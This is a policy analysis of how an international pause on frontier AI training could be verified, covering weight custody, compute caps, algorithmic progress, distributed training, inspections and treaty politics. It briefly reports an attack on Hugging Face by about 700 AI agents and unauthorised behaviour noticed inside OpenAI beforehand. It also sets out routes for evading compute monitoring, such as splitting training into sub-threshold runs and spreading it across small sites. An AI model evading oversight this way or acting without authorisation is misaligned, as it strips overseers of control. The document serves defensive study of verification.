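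If development continued at its present pace, a gap of that size would make strict custody useful only temporarily, because open models would match today's closed ones in less than a year. Under a halt, the gap would stop closing because nobody could legally train the next open model. Custody rules are therefore more useful as part of a training limit than on their own. A training limit without custody rules could fail the first time somebody published a closed model's weights.

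Violations of a ban on publishing further large models would be easy to detect, because publication is the only transfer of weights that the whole world can see. If the publisher hadn't altered the file, governments could use a registry to identify the model's owner and punish them under the agreement. But they couldn't recall the published model, so they could only monitor how people used and retrained it.

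### Which kind of custody would help most?

A registry, guarded storage, joint custody and control of the chips would each solve a different part of the problem. The registry is the easiest to justify because governments could set one up without new technology, it reveals almost nothing, and it separates old models from new ones. But it cannot detect a hidden copy, so it would be a poor choice for an agreement that could include only one measure.

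Guarded storage is the most developed approach, because companies already want it for their own reasons. The SL5 draft lists in detail what inspectors could look for, such as a second person present whenever someone enters a sensitive area. The burden on companies depends on how strict the rules are. Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for anyone at all under SL5. MIRI's draft lets companies keep selling access to existing models, so its rules for at least those models would have to be weaker than SL5.

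Joint custody would go further by preventing the owner from using the weights alone. The owner could encrypt the model and split the key so that two governments each held half. Neither could run the model without the other, and both would know about any request to run it. This achieves little for an existing model, because the owner could have kept an unencrypted copy.

Joint custody makes much more sense for a new model that a state trains, with permission, at a site that both governments guard from the first day, because every checkpoint would be in joint custody from the start. The weights would still have to be unencrypted inside the chips during the calculation, so the two governments would face the same trust problem as with Shavit's shared cluster. They might accept this for one shared project, but it's hard to imagine them doing it for every company.

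The remaining option is to accept that copies will escape and to control the chips needed to run them. This would work well against someone trying to run a stolen model at scale, because they would have to either declare a big cluster or hide it.

It would work less well against a small operation. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and 16 H100s have about 1.28 TB of memory, enough to hold a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight. If the model used 49 billion weights per token, as V4-Pro does, and the chips ran at only 5 per cent of their peak speed, they would produce about 8,000 tokens a second. That could run more than 250 agents at 30 tokens a second each, compared with the roughly 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

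A few hundred agents may be manageable if the model is no more capable than today's, but far too many if it can do AI research better than people can. Drafters could lower the threshold to fewer than 16 chips. Eight H100s, the number in a standard server, have 640 GB of memory, so the same model would no longer fit unless somebody compressed it to half a byte per weight, which engineers already do routinely. The lower threshold would also require inspectors to visit every university department and small company that owned two servers.

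## Does a limit on large runs still work when smaller runs achieve more?

A FLOP cap limits the arithmetic used to train a model, but states would adopt it because of what the finished model might do. Developers can make models more capable without exceeding the cap, so an agreement that works in its first year may not work in its fifth.

### Ways to gain capability under the limit

Better algorithms and data let developers train more capable models with the same amount of compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, took about the same amount of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gpt-oss-20b does much better on a standard test of general knowledge. A FLOP limit would treat the two runs alike. Drafters could instead limit "effective compute", the actual FLOP multiplied by the gain from better methods,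 but inspectors would then have to agree on a multiplier for every new method.

A developer can also keep training an existing model. Of the four proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only MIRI's draft sets a limit on this further training, at 10²³ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would instead require a licence for any change, however small, that makes a model more capable.

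The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same weights, either in its definitions or in its article on training. Nobody has to report a run below 10²² FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can finish in about seven hours. A hundred such runs, each starting from the weights the last one produced, would take a month and add up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors could argue that all hundred form a single run, since the draft's definition covers training in stages, but the developer could reasonably argue that they are separate runs.

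A clearer rule would add up all the training compute behind a set of weights. For models older than the agreement, the count would start on the day it took effect. Shavit's training transcripts would make this possible for declared runs, but universities and hobbyists would have to start keeping records too.

The compute used for distillation, which means training a "student" model on another model's outputs, is harder to count. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A FLOP limit covers the student's training but not the computation used to generate the outputs it learns from. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro generated a trillion tokens of text to train a student with 10 billion active weights, generating the text would take 9.8 × 10²² FLOP and training the student would take 6 ×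 10²², so counting only the training would miss more than half of the computation.

It would be awkward to count the compute a teacher model uses to generate a student model's training data, because this is ordinary inference that the developer could buy from another company. Counting the compute used to train the teacher as well would go too far, since any student of Llama 3.1 405B would then start at 38 times MIRI's limit.

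Reinforcement learning raises the same question. MIRI's draft does not specify whether the computation used to generate answers counts toward the total. If a model generates ten answers for each one it learns from, generation takes about 20 operations per weight for every six in training. Leaving out generation would then exclude about three-quarters of the computation.

A developer can also improve a finished model's outputs by letting it work longer on each task, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. A training limit does not cover this. Drafters would struggle to write a FLOP limit for single tasks, because even a million tokens of reasoning by V4-Pro takes only about 10¹⁷ FLOP, a ten-millionth of what MIRI would allow for training.

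### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Scher and colleagues assume that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper covering pre-training from 2012 to 2023. The paper treats each year's better methods as if they multiplied the size of the model and its data by a constant factor.

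*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two other sources with similar figures, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. One is Dario Amodei's guess of about 4×, and the other is an estimate of 3× based on the falling prices of open models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6×. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and fitted this formula:

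capability = k × log(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra computation buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and the average k was 0.168, so:

yearly gain = exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k is the weak point because Ho and colleagues could base it on only three families of Meta's Llama models. They estimated gains of 5× and 4× from two families and 20× from the third. They distrust the third estimate but found no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1× to 50×. They left out distilled models and, for lack of data, assumed that the gain is the same for small runs as for large ones.

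The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, a MIRI researcher traced how the smallest training run that reached it shrank between 2023 and 2025, with post-training included. The median reduction was 16× a year, and an average that gave some levels more weight was about 60×. A commenter called this an overestimate, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The researcher forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 200×.

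These rates give very different lifetimes for a fixed limit. Suppose that a certain result needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The time until it needs only 10²⁴, a hundredth as much, is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly gain)

| Yearly gain | What the estimate measures | Time to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training compute for a given performance, 2012–2023 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | Training compute for a given score across many benchmarks, without distilled models | 2.6 years |
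| 16× | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training, 2023–2025 (median) | 1.7 years |
| 60× | The same, as a weighted average | 1.1 years |

Over that time, the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run would fall from about 29,000 to 290, far too few for a satellite search to find.

The 60× figure is the most alarming estimate but probably the least relevant to an agreement signed soon. It measures how quickly developers reproduce existing models' abilities, presumably often by training on those models' outputs. MIRI's draft leaves existing models legal, so building others that match them adds little danger. The agreement has to prevent models more capable than any that exist, and the slower estimates are more relevant to that goal.

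If William Fithian is right that GPT-6 Astra took at least 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, runs at MIRI's limit could not match it for at least five and a half years with training efficiency improving 3× a year, or a little over three years at 6×. The rate of improvement would matter much more if states signed an agreement only after someone had built a dangerous model, because many others might then be able to reproduce it within a year or two.

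### Would a pause slow the gains as well?

All these estimates come from a period when developers were also rapidly adding chips. Training compute for the largest models has grown about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If progress in training methods depends on that growth, a cap would slow that progress too, and the times in the table would be too short.

There is some evidence that algorithmic improvements help large runs more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation for the same result in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10¹⁶. In an extrapolation to the size of runs in 2023, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent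 of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

A couple of old inventions that help more as runs grow may therefore account for what looks like a steady stream of new ones. A cap would stop runs from growing, which would end that part of the gain. The evidence is shaky, though, because, as Epoch AI points out, the paper's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and it extrapolates from them across five orders of magnitude.

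Researchers may also need a lot of computation to find new methods. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, a forum post, argues that most clever algorithms would not exist if computing had stayed expensive. The commenter says researchers find them by trial and error, then describe a neater process in their papers.

However, Epoch AI observes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Similarly, METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Neither observation shows what would happen under a cap, because the companies still had enormous numbers of chips for experiments.

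The transformer comparison also suggests that some important discoveries need very little computation. One H100 can do 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in little more than a minute, and MIRI's draft would let anyone run experiments 300,000 times larger without reporting them. The original discovery was harder than the comparison suggests, because the researchers already knew which design to test. Even so, a cap on large runs seems unlikely to stop people from finding better methods in small ones. Scher and colleagues add that much more efficient algorithms probably exist, since people learn from far less data than AI models do.

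A pause would probably slow the gains without stopping them. If it cut the yearly gain from 3× to 1.5×, the compute needed for a given capability would take 11 years to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, instead of 4.2. That would be a big improvement, but nobody has good evidence for how much a pause would slow the gains. Koopmanschap and Barten leave measuring the effect of even a ban on research to future work.

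### Many small sites instead of one large one

Smaller runs are also more practical to divide among many small sites that exchange updates over the internet. MIRI's draft forbids this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that the original wording was hard to enforce. Each site could stay below the threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, and an owner whose site was discovered could deny that it was part of a larger run.

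A MIRI researcher simulated such networks, extrapolating from published experiments to sizes that nobody has tried. In response, MIRI extended the monitoring rule to any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires five times as many sites.

MIRI thinks that other countries would very probably discover a network of that size. Technicians would have to visit each of its tens of thousands of sites to install and repair equipment, and any technician could report the network in return for protection. The census of chips at the start of the agreement would leave few spare chips to collect, and inspectors who found one site might trace its traffic to others.

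The argument about technicians is convincing for a frontier-scale run but weaker for a run just above MIRI's own limit, which would need a much smaller network, so fewer people would have to keep quiet. Better algorithms would shrink that network further every year.

Inspections may also help less than MIRI suggests. Under the draft, the United States and China must both consent to a surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either could block one on its own territory. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year unless the two agreed to change the number.

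### Lowering the limit

The obvious response to better algorithms is to lower the limit as fast as they improve. If the limit fell by a factor of 3 each year, MIRI's limit would go from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. The threshold for unmonitored clusters would have to fall too, from 16 H100s to one after two and a half years, and after 4.2 years to about a sixth of one, which is roughly the speed of a high-end gaming card.

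Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think that doing so would be morally undesirable. Barnett and colleagues give such monitoring their lowest rating for technical readiness, which means that not even a working prototype exists. Better hardware adds to the problem. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If the computation needed to reach a given capability also fell by a factor of 3 each year, the cost of reaching it would fall by a factor of almost 4.

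Starting with a higher limit would postpone these difficulties only briefly. If governments lowered the 10²⁷ limit in *A Narrow Path* by a factor of 3 each year, then after roughly three years a 100-day run at the limit would need only about 10,000 H100s, which is close to the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find. In the meantime, developers could legally train much larger models than MIRI would allow.

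Someone also has to decide to lower the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the Technical Body could lower it immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. If one country's companies were training just below the old limit, its government could restore that limit by not approving the change.

### Restricting research

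Scher and colleagues would rather slow the research that produces these gains. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the average rate of improvement. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress. Inspectors might get little warning of the next invention like it.

Research restrictions would have to work extremely well to support a long halt. *A Narrow Path* proposes a halt of 20 years. To keep the computation needed for a given result from falling by more than a factor of 100 in that time, the yearly efficiency gain would have to stay below 1.26×. Halving the present rate would still leave it far above that limit.

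American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in former AI companies. Inspectors would also check approved training runs for unfamiliar methods, since a new method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. This check can't catch researchers who keep their discovery for a secret run.

The number of people to watch depends on how widely the rule applies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Two large governments could regularly interview 5,000 people. The governments could also pay them to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did for Soviet nuclear scientists from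 1994.

Small groups are a bigger problem than large secret projects. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large project, but accept that a few people with ordinary computers might be able to develop a different kind of AI. Such a group would not need to buy specialised chips, so most methods for finding hidden training runs would not detect it.

The forbidden work would also be hard to define. If better data explains most of the recent gains, as Epoch AI suspects, a ban limited to algorithms would miss much of what drives progress. Surge AI, which supplies training data, already has revenue of more than $1 billion. The Technical Body could bar new data methods from approved runs, but the same expert-written chemistry problems might be used to train a permitted drug-discovery model or a forbidden general one. Barnett and colleagues rate tracking key researchers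 as technically ready, but they say that defining the prohibited research and monitoring researchers' computers would both take significant effort.

### Controlling post-training and inference

Inspectors could check a limit on post-training at declared sites with much the same methods as for the original limit, as long as they knew which weights each run started from. The limit would be harder to enforce at undeclared sites because post-training needs fewer chips. Researchers have suggested building models that resist retraining or that run only on particular hardware. Barnett and colleagues give both ideas their lowest readiness rating, and neither would help with weights that are already public.

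Limits on inference would be even harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. A model may perform the same calculations whether it is improving a training algorithm for a university course or for a secret laboratory. Even classifiers that scanned every prompt might not distinguish the two uses.

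| Rule | What inspectors would have to establish | Difficulty compared with the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory limit on clusters | How much memory a group of chips has | About the same |
| Adding up successive runs | The full training history of a set of weights | Slightly harder at declared sites, much harder elsewhere |
| Lower FLOP limit | That no smaller group of chips did a forbidden run | Harder each time the limit falls |
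| Counting distillation | Which model wrote the training data, and with how much computation | Harder |
| Research restrictions | What thousands of people are working on | Much harder |
| Limits on inference | The purpose of otherwise permitted work | Much harder |

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought they could leave inference mostly unrestricted, because existing models did not obviously seem capable of doing much to advance superintelligence. A year later, METR found faster progress at Anthropic. If help from the company's own models explains part of that progress, it is harder to assume that existing models can contribute little. An agreement signed now might therefore need some limits on inference from the start.

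## How much certainty would governments need, and what secrets would they give up for it?

Even good checks on chips, training runs and weights will sometimes miss a violation. Before signing an agreement, a government would have to decide how much undetected cheating it could risk, and how much of its own companies' work it would let a rival see in return for lowering that risk.

### Why one missed run matters more than one missed missile

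New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, set a ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. If one side had hidden ten more, it would have exceeded the ceiling by less than 1.5 per cent, and each country could still have destroyed the other. To gain a real advantage, a country would have had to build and hide missiles for years, giving the other side many chances to notice.

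An agreement against loss of control has much less room for error. Catching nine prohibited runs out of ten would not be enough if the tenth produced a system that people could not correct or stop.

Some invented numbers show how the risk adds up. Suppose that a is the chance that somebody attempts a forbidden run in a given year, and d is the chance that inspectors detect the attempt in time. Then:

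chance that at least one run escapes notice in ten years = 1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))¹⁰

| Chance of an attempt each year | Chance of timely detection | Chance that at least one run escapes in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 22% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 5% | 99% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% |

The last row accounts for deterrence. A government that expects to be caught is less likely to try to cheat, so better detection lowers both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

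Governments need to detect a forbidden run early enough to act. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article on arms control and AI, Daley (2026) points out that finding a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. If inspectors eventually found 90 per cent of forbidden runs, but a third of those too late, they would catch only 60 per cent in time. The ten-year risk would then rise from 5 per cent to 18 per cent.

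Most forbidden runs would probably not be catastrophic, though. A run just above MIRI's limit would use less computation than many existing models took to train. If one forbidden run in ten produced an uncontrollable system, the ten-year risk of such a system would be about 2.5 per cent with a 50 per cent chance of detection, and about 0.5 per cent with a 90 per cent chance. Governments could therefore insist on near-certainty only for the largest runs, which are the easiest to find, and accept weaker evidence for runs close to the limit. They would have to revise that division as smaller runs produced more capable models.

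Loss of control also differs from a military threat because a government that cheats may be the first to be harmed. A government that believed a training run would create an uncontrollable system would have little reason to attempt it. Governments are more likely to cheat if they think they could control the system, or if they suspect a rival is already cheating. Verification can ease that suspicion, but it doesn't correct a government's overconfidence in its ability to control the system.

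An imperfect agreement is best compared with no agreement, under which companies would carry out these runs openly, probably several times a year. A 22 per cent chance that one escapes detection in a decade would be far better, unless the agreement led careful developers to stop while a careless one continued in secret.

### The dispute over three inspections or seven

The United States and the Soviet Union argued about a similar question in early 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. As Daley recounts, seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven.

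Neither number would have brought certainty. Suppose, again with invented figures, that seismographs recorded 100 suspicious tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose tremors at random would have about a 14 per cent chance of visiting at least one test with three visits, and about a 31 per cent chance with seven. In practice they would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better, but a government could not calculate which probability was good enough.

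Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty the government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, where verifying a ban would have required intrusive inspections.

A state could muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. How well this would hide a test depended on the rock, the construction and whether the digging would be noticed. Both sides in Washington could therefore use the technical evidence to support their case. Opponents of a test ban assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy, while supporters assumed that it would be hard. Daley draws this history from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher.

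He expects the same argument over AI. Someone who dislikes an agreement can always describe another possible evasion, such as a run split among many sites, and demand that inspectors rule it out. Some of these demands would be based on real flaws, and others would be attempts to block the agreement. The two are often hard to tell apart, because someone may be right about the technology and still have no intention of supporting a better version.

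MIRI's draft allows a maximum of 20 surprise inspections a year in each country. Such a limit needs an explanation of how many suspicious sites the drafters expect and what chance of missing a real one they would accept. Otherwise, negotiators could easily end up haggling over the number, as they did in 1963.

### What monitoring gives away

Inspections in 1963 would also have given each side opportunities for espionage, and this problem is worse for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) observes that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. Daley uses the paper's comparison between missile silos and biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and is easy to recognize. A fermenter may be producing beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector has to enter a factory full of commercial secrets to find out which.

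A big AI data centre has something in common with both. It is an industrial site that is easy to find, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector checking the size of one training run might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival could also use the answers to work out how quickly the country could assemble computing power in a crisis, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for secret work.

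Even very small disclosures add up. Suppose that a trusted machine tells inspectors once a week whether each of 50 clusters has been training a model, answering only yes or no. Over a year the inspectors would receive 2,600 answers. They would learn nothing about how the models work, but they could compile a calendar of when each company trains. Daley adds that a rival could combine such records with satellite images, job advertisements and publications, or keep them until better AI can extract more from them.

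His main claim is that these problems reinforce one another. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home and abroad use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which expose more secrets. Better analysis software doesn't necessarily help, because as it gets better at recognising a forbidden run, it also gets better at working out other things from the same data.

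This cycle is a convincing account of how negotiations could go wrong, but it is not inevitable. Some methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs or recomputation inside a sealed cluster, are meant to provide more assurance without revealing more. Daley has a similar goal, which he calls "filterability". Inspectors should be able to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody has shown this to be possible for frontier computing when one of the parties is a hostile state. In the meantime, governments would have to either accept weaker evidence or reveal more of their secrets.

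Daley also assumes a milder agreement than a training cap. In his example, the United States and China are allowed to train large models but must declare each run in advance and let the other side monitor it. Both might want this if neither expects a short lead to last. A country that expected a lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival, let alone accept a cap.

### Inspectors inside the laboratory

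Whole-Lab Inspection, the proposal to place American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, would expose almost all of the companies' secrets. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could get most of what they need from systems the companies already operate. Companies keep logs of the jobs staff submit to the chips, and most record employees' screens and keystrokes to produce training data. Inspectors could use AI agents to search these records, the code and internal messages for possible violations, then question the people involved.

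Hardware checks such as power meters and network taps may show that a cluster spent a week on reinforcement learning, but inspectors who can read the training data could see whether the company was teaching the model medical diagnosis or how to write better training code. They could then allow work in some fields and forbid it in others. They could also test a model before and after post-training and object if its abilities had risen too far.

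Inspectors could pick out the jobs that use the most computing power and ask what each one is for. That would help with rules about purpose, such as Anthropic's promise not to use a new model for certain research for 14 days. AI Frontiers also suggests limiting how long agents may work without supervision and whether they may start training runs themselves.

Such access might have helped before the attack on Hugging Face. An inspector reading OpenAI's internal messages could have asked about the unauthorised behaviour that one team noticed in May, but might have missed it among thousands of messages.

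In return, a rival would learn a great deal. The proposed access is read-only and excludes the weights, but it includes a company's code and the discussions in which researchers explain what worked. Inspectors who read these could remember a better training method.

AI Frontiers replies that these secrets leak anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on widely shared internal channels. Foreign governments can bribe or coerce staff and break into networks. In this view, an agreement would only legalise access that a capable intelligence service already has.

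Events in September 2026 partly support this. The FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times. China's commerce ministry defended the practice, known as distillation, as normal in the industry.

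But AI Frontiers probably underestimates the difference between stealing secrets and being allowed to inspect them. Inspectors with permission to read everything would get a complete and current picture, whereas a thief gets fragments, may misunderstand them and has to worry about discovery. A government that has just accused its rival of stealing from its companies would also struggle to explain to voters why it was letting the rival's officials in.

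The two sides would also give up unequal amounts of secret information. Chinese developers publish more of their methods, so American inspectors might learn less than Chinese inspectors. The same article reports an estimate that China has one-seventh of America's computing power. Methods that achieve more with each chip could therefore be especially valuable to China if the agreement collapsed.

A company's records can also contain other people's secrets. Anthropic said some users from China's armed forces and defence companies had entered surveillance data and weapons plans into its Claude model. An inspector who could search customer conversations might learn more about the customers than about the company.

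AI Frontiers also compares its inspectors with the Americans and Russians who visited each other's bases and counted warheads. This precedent suggests that rivals can admit inspectors, but it has weakened. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later, as Albertson (2026) notes in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*. A warhead count also reveals much less than a laboratory's records would, since someone who learns that a missile carries three warheads still cannot build one.

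Governments could expose fewer secrets by giving inspectors the widest access only when there is real suspicion of a violation. For example, a country's own auditors could read a company's records every day, while foreign inspectors checked random samples and could demand more if they found a discrepancy. But the foreign inspectors would depend on auditors whose government might be directing the violation.

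### Whistleblowers and interviews

A whistleblower can provide strong evidence while revealing very little. An engineer who reports a hidden cluster only has to say where it is and what it is doing. Inspectors can confirm the report without asking how the training method works.

Small or carefully staffed projects are the hardest to expose this way. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87 per cent with 200 people and 18 per cent with 20. If the government picks 200 especially loyal people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is also about 18 per cent.

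In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US Congress legislate whistleblower protections together with duties to report incidents. They cite the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use of a model was involved. These reports could also help whistleblowers, because inspectors could compare an employee's account with what the company told the government.

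American law would not protect an engineer in China who reported to an American inspector, and the same is true of Chinese law and engineers in America. An agreement would need to let people contact the inspectorate directly, and would probably need to offer them and their families safety abroad. A government could also use this channel to make false accusations against a rival, so inspectors would have to treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

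Inspectors could interview members of a team without waiting for anyone to come forward. They could ask each person the same questions separately, then compare the answers with one another and with the records. Dozens of people would find it difficult to stay consistent about what they did on particular days, even if they had memorised a cover story.

Interviews would also cost little. If inspectors spent one working day a year on each of the roughly 5,000 researchers at the top AI companies, 25 interviewers could do the job. Getting honest answers would be harder, since an employee who expects a government minder to hear about the conversation has good reason to repeat the official account. The inspected side would also worry that questions about what a researcher works on could lead to questions about how to do it. An agreed list of questions would help prevent this, but it would also make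 answers easier to rehearse.

| Check | What it could establish | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers from a trusted machine | Whether a declared run followed a rule | When companies train, if inspectors ask often |
| Power and traffic readings | Roughly how busy the chips were | Capacity, outages and schedules |
| Whistleblower reports | That a hidden project exists | Whatever the informant chooses to reveal |
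| Interviews | What staff are working on, if they answer honestly | Names, teams and perhaps some methods |
| Inspectors inside the laboratory | The content and purpose of training and research | Most of the company's methods and plans |

### The case that no treaty will happen

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, founders of the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published the results as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of Doom Debates, that a treaty was a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it, and that the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today.

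The brothers think some kind of deal will eventually follow an "AI Chernobyl", an accident with a large death toll. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. Trump would then negotiate directly with Xi, and the brothers want the United States to have enforcement tools ready by that point.

People who have negotiated with China have further reasons for doubt. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at AI talks in Geneva in 2024, told Summers (2026), in *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, that the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser at the time, said that Beijing naturally sees American proposals for limits as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). If so, Chinese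 officials might see a request for inspectors the same way.

Others object to an agreement even if China would sign one. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the claim that the United States, China and others are investing so much in AI because it could greatly increase a state's power. That potential also gives every party a strong motive to cheat, so a sceptic can reasonably demand better evidence than missile inspectors ever had.

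The objection about the Senate is the easiest to answer. A formal treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so one without broad support would fail, but presidents can also conclude executive agreements, which do not need that approval. These are less durable, because the next president can usually abandon them. Even with an executive agreement, forcing private companies to admit foreign inspectors would probably require legislation.

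Whether the necessary technology exists depends on how much secrecy governments insist on keeping. Whole-Lab Inspection requires no new technology but exposes almost everything, while methods that would protect secrets are years from being ready. AI Frontiers and the Harris brothers may therefore disagree more about what secrets governments would give up than about what is technically possible. Fist and colleagues recommend faster work on verification between parties that distrust each other, which would make sense under either view.

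The Group of Scientific Experts did similar work on nuclear testing before governments were ready for a treaty. It spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks an AI version would have to move much faster, in short cycles of testing what each method detects and what secrets it leaks.

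There is some historical support for the idea that a crisis would change governments' minds. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Hotline Agreement and the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Their earlier nuclear negotiations had produced no substantive results. But the Cuban crisis ended without a nuclear war. If loss of control is irreversible, waiting for an accident that kills millions before signing an agreement would be very dangerous, and the first serious accident might leave no one able to negotiate.

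China's attitude to inspections may also be changing. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* reports that American and Chinese officials have informally discussed visiting each other's nuclear sites, and that one source said the Chinese raised the idea. The talks are preliminary, and China still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal. Occasional visits to a nuclear laboratory would be much less intrusive than stationing an American permanently at DeepSeek, but they would give both countries some practice with inspections.

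### What to do about an ambiguous finding

Inspectors will mostly find ambiguous evidence, and rarely a model that is clearly forbidden. For example, a training step may not match the record when they repeat it, a few per cent of chip-hours may be unexplained, or a warehouse may use electricity around the clock. Each could be a sign of cheating or have an innocent cause.

Most alarms may well be false, even with fairly good methods. Suppose that the yearly chance of a forbidden run is again 5 per cent, that inspectors detect a real one 90 per cent of the time, and that in a year without one they have a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. The yearly chance of a real alarm is then 4.5 per cent and that of a false one 9.5 per cent, so only about one alarm in three would be real.

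If a second, independent method with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the chance of a real violation rises to about 81 per cent, and a third such alarm would bring it to 97 per cent. If the first alarm was a mismatched training step, for instance, inspectors should repeat the step on another chip and interview the staff, because running the same test on the same chip would add almost no evidence.

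The natural first response is to ask for an explanation. The United States and Russia staff nuclear risk reduction centres around the clock. On 11 September 2001, the United States used the link between these centres to assure Moscow that its heightened defences were not directed at Russia, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations. The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 might serve a similar purpose if the two governments gave it technical staff and agreed how quickly each must reply.

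The deadline should depend on how fast the suspected site could finish a forbidden run. By the earlier arithmetic, 100 H100s would need 290 days to reach MIRI's limit, so inspectors could spend a month on the case. A site with 10,000 would need three days, so its owner would have to suspend the disputed work immediately and preserve the logs and checkpoints while inspectors investigated. An innocent company would lose some time, but the parties could agree to share the expense of the delay.

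If the explanation is not good enough, inspectors would need wider access to the site. Daley calls for a rapid challenge process, in which a joint technical body can request access under agreed conditions, followed by escalating consequences such as closer inspection and a suspension of access to each other's markets. The parties should define a serious breach in advance, because after an accusation each would favour the definition that suited its case.

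The end of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a warning about agreeing on verification too late. The United States accused Russia of developing a banned missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, told Laurel Baker (2024) that in October 2020 Vladimir Putin offered to limit the missile and accept verification measures. Those measures might have been more useful before the treaty ended.

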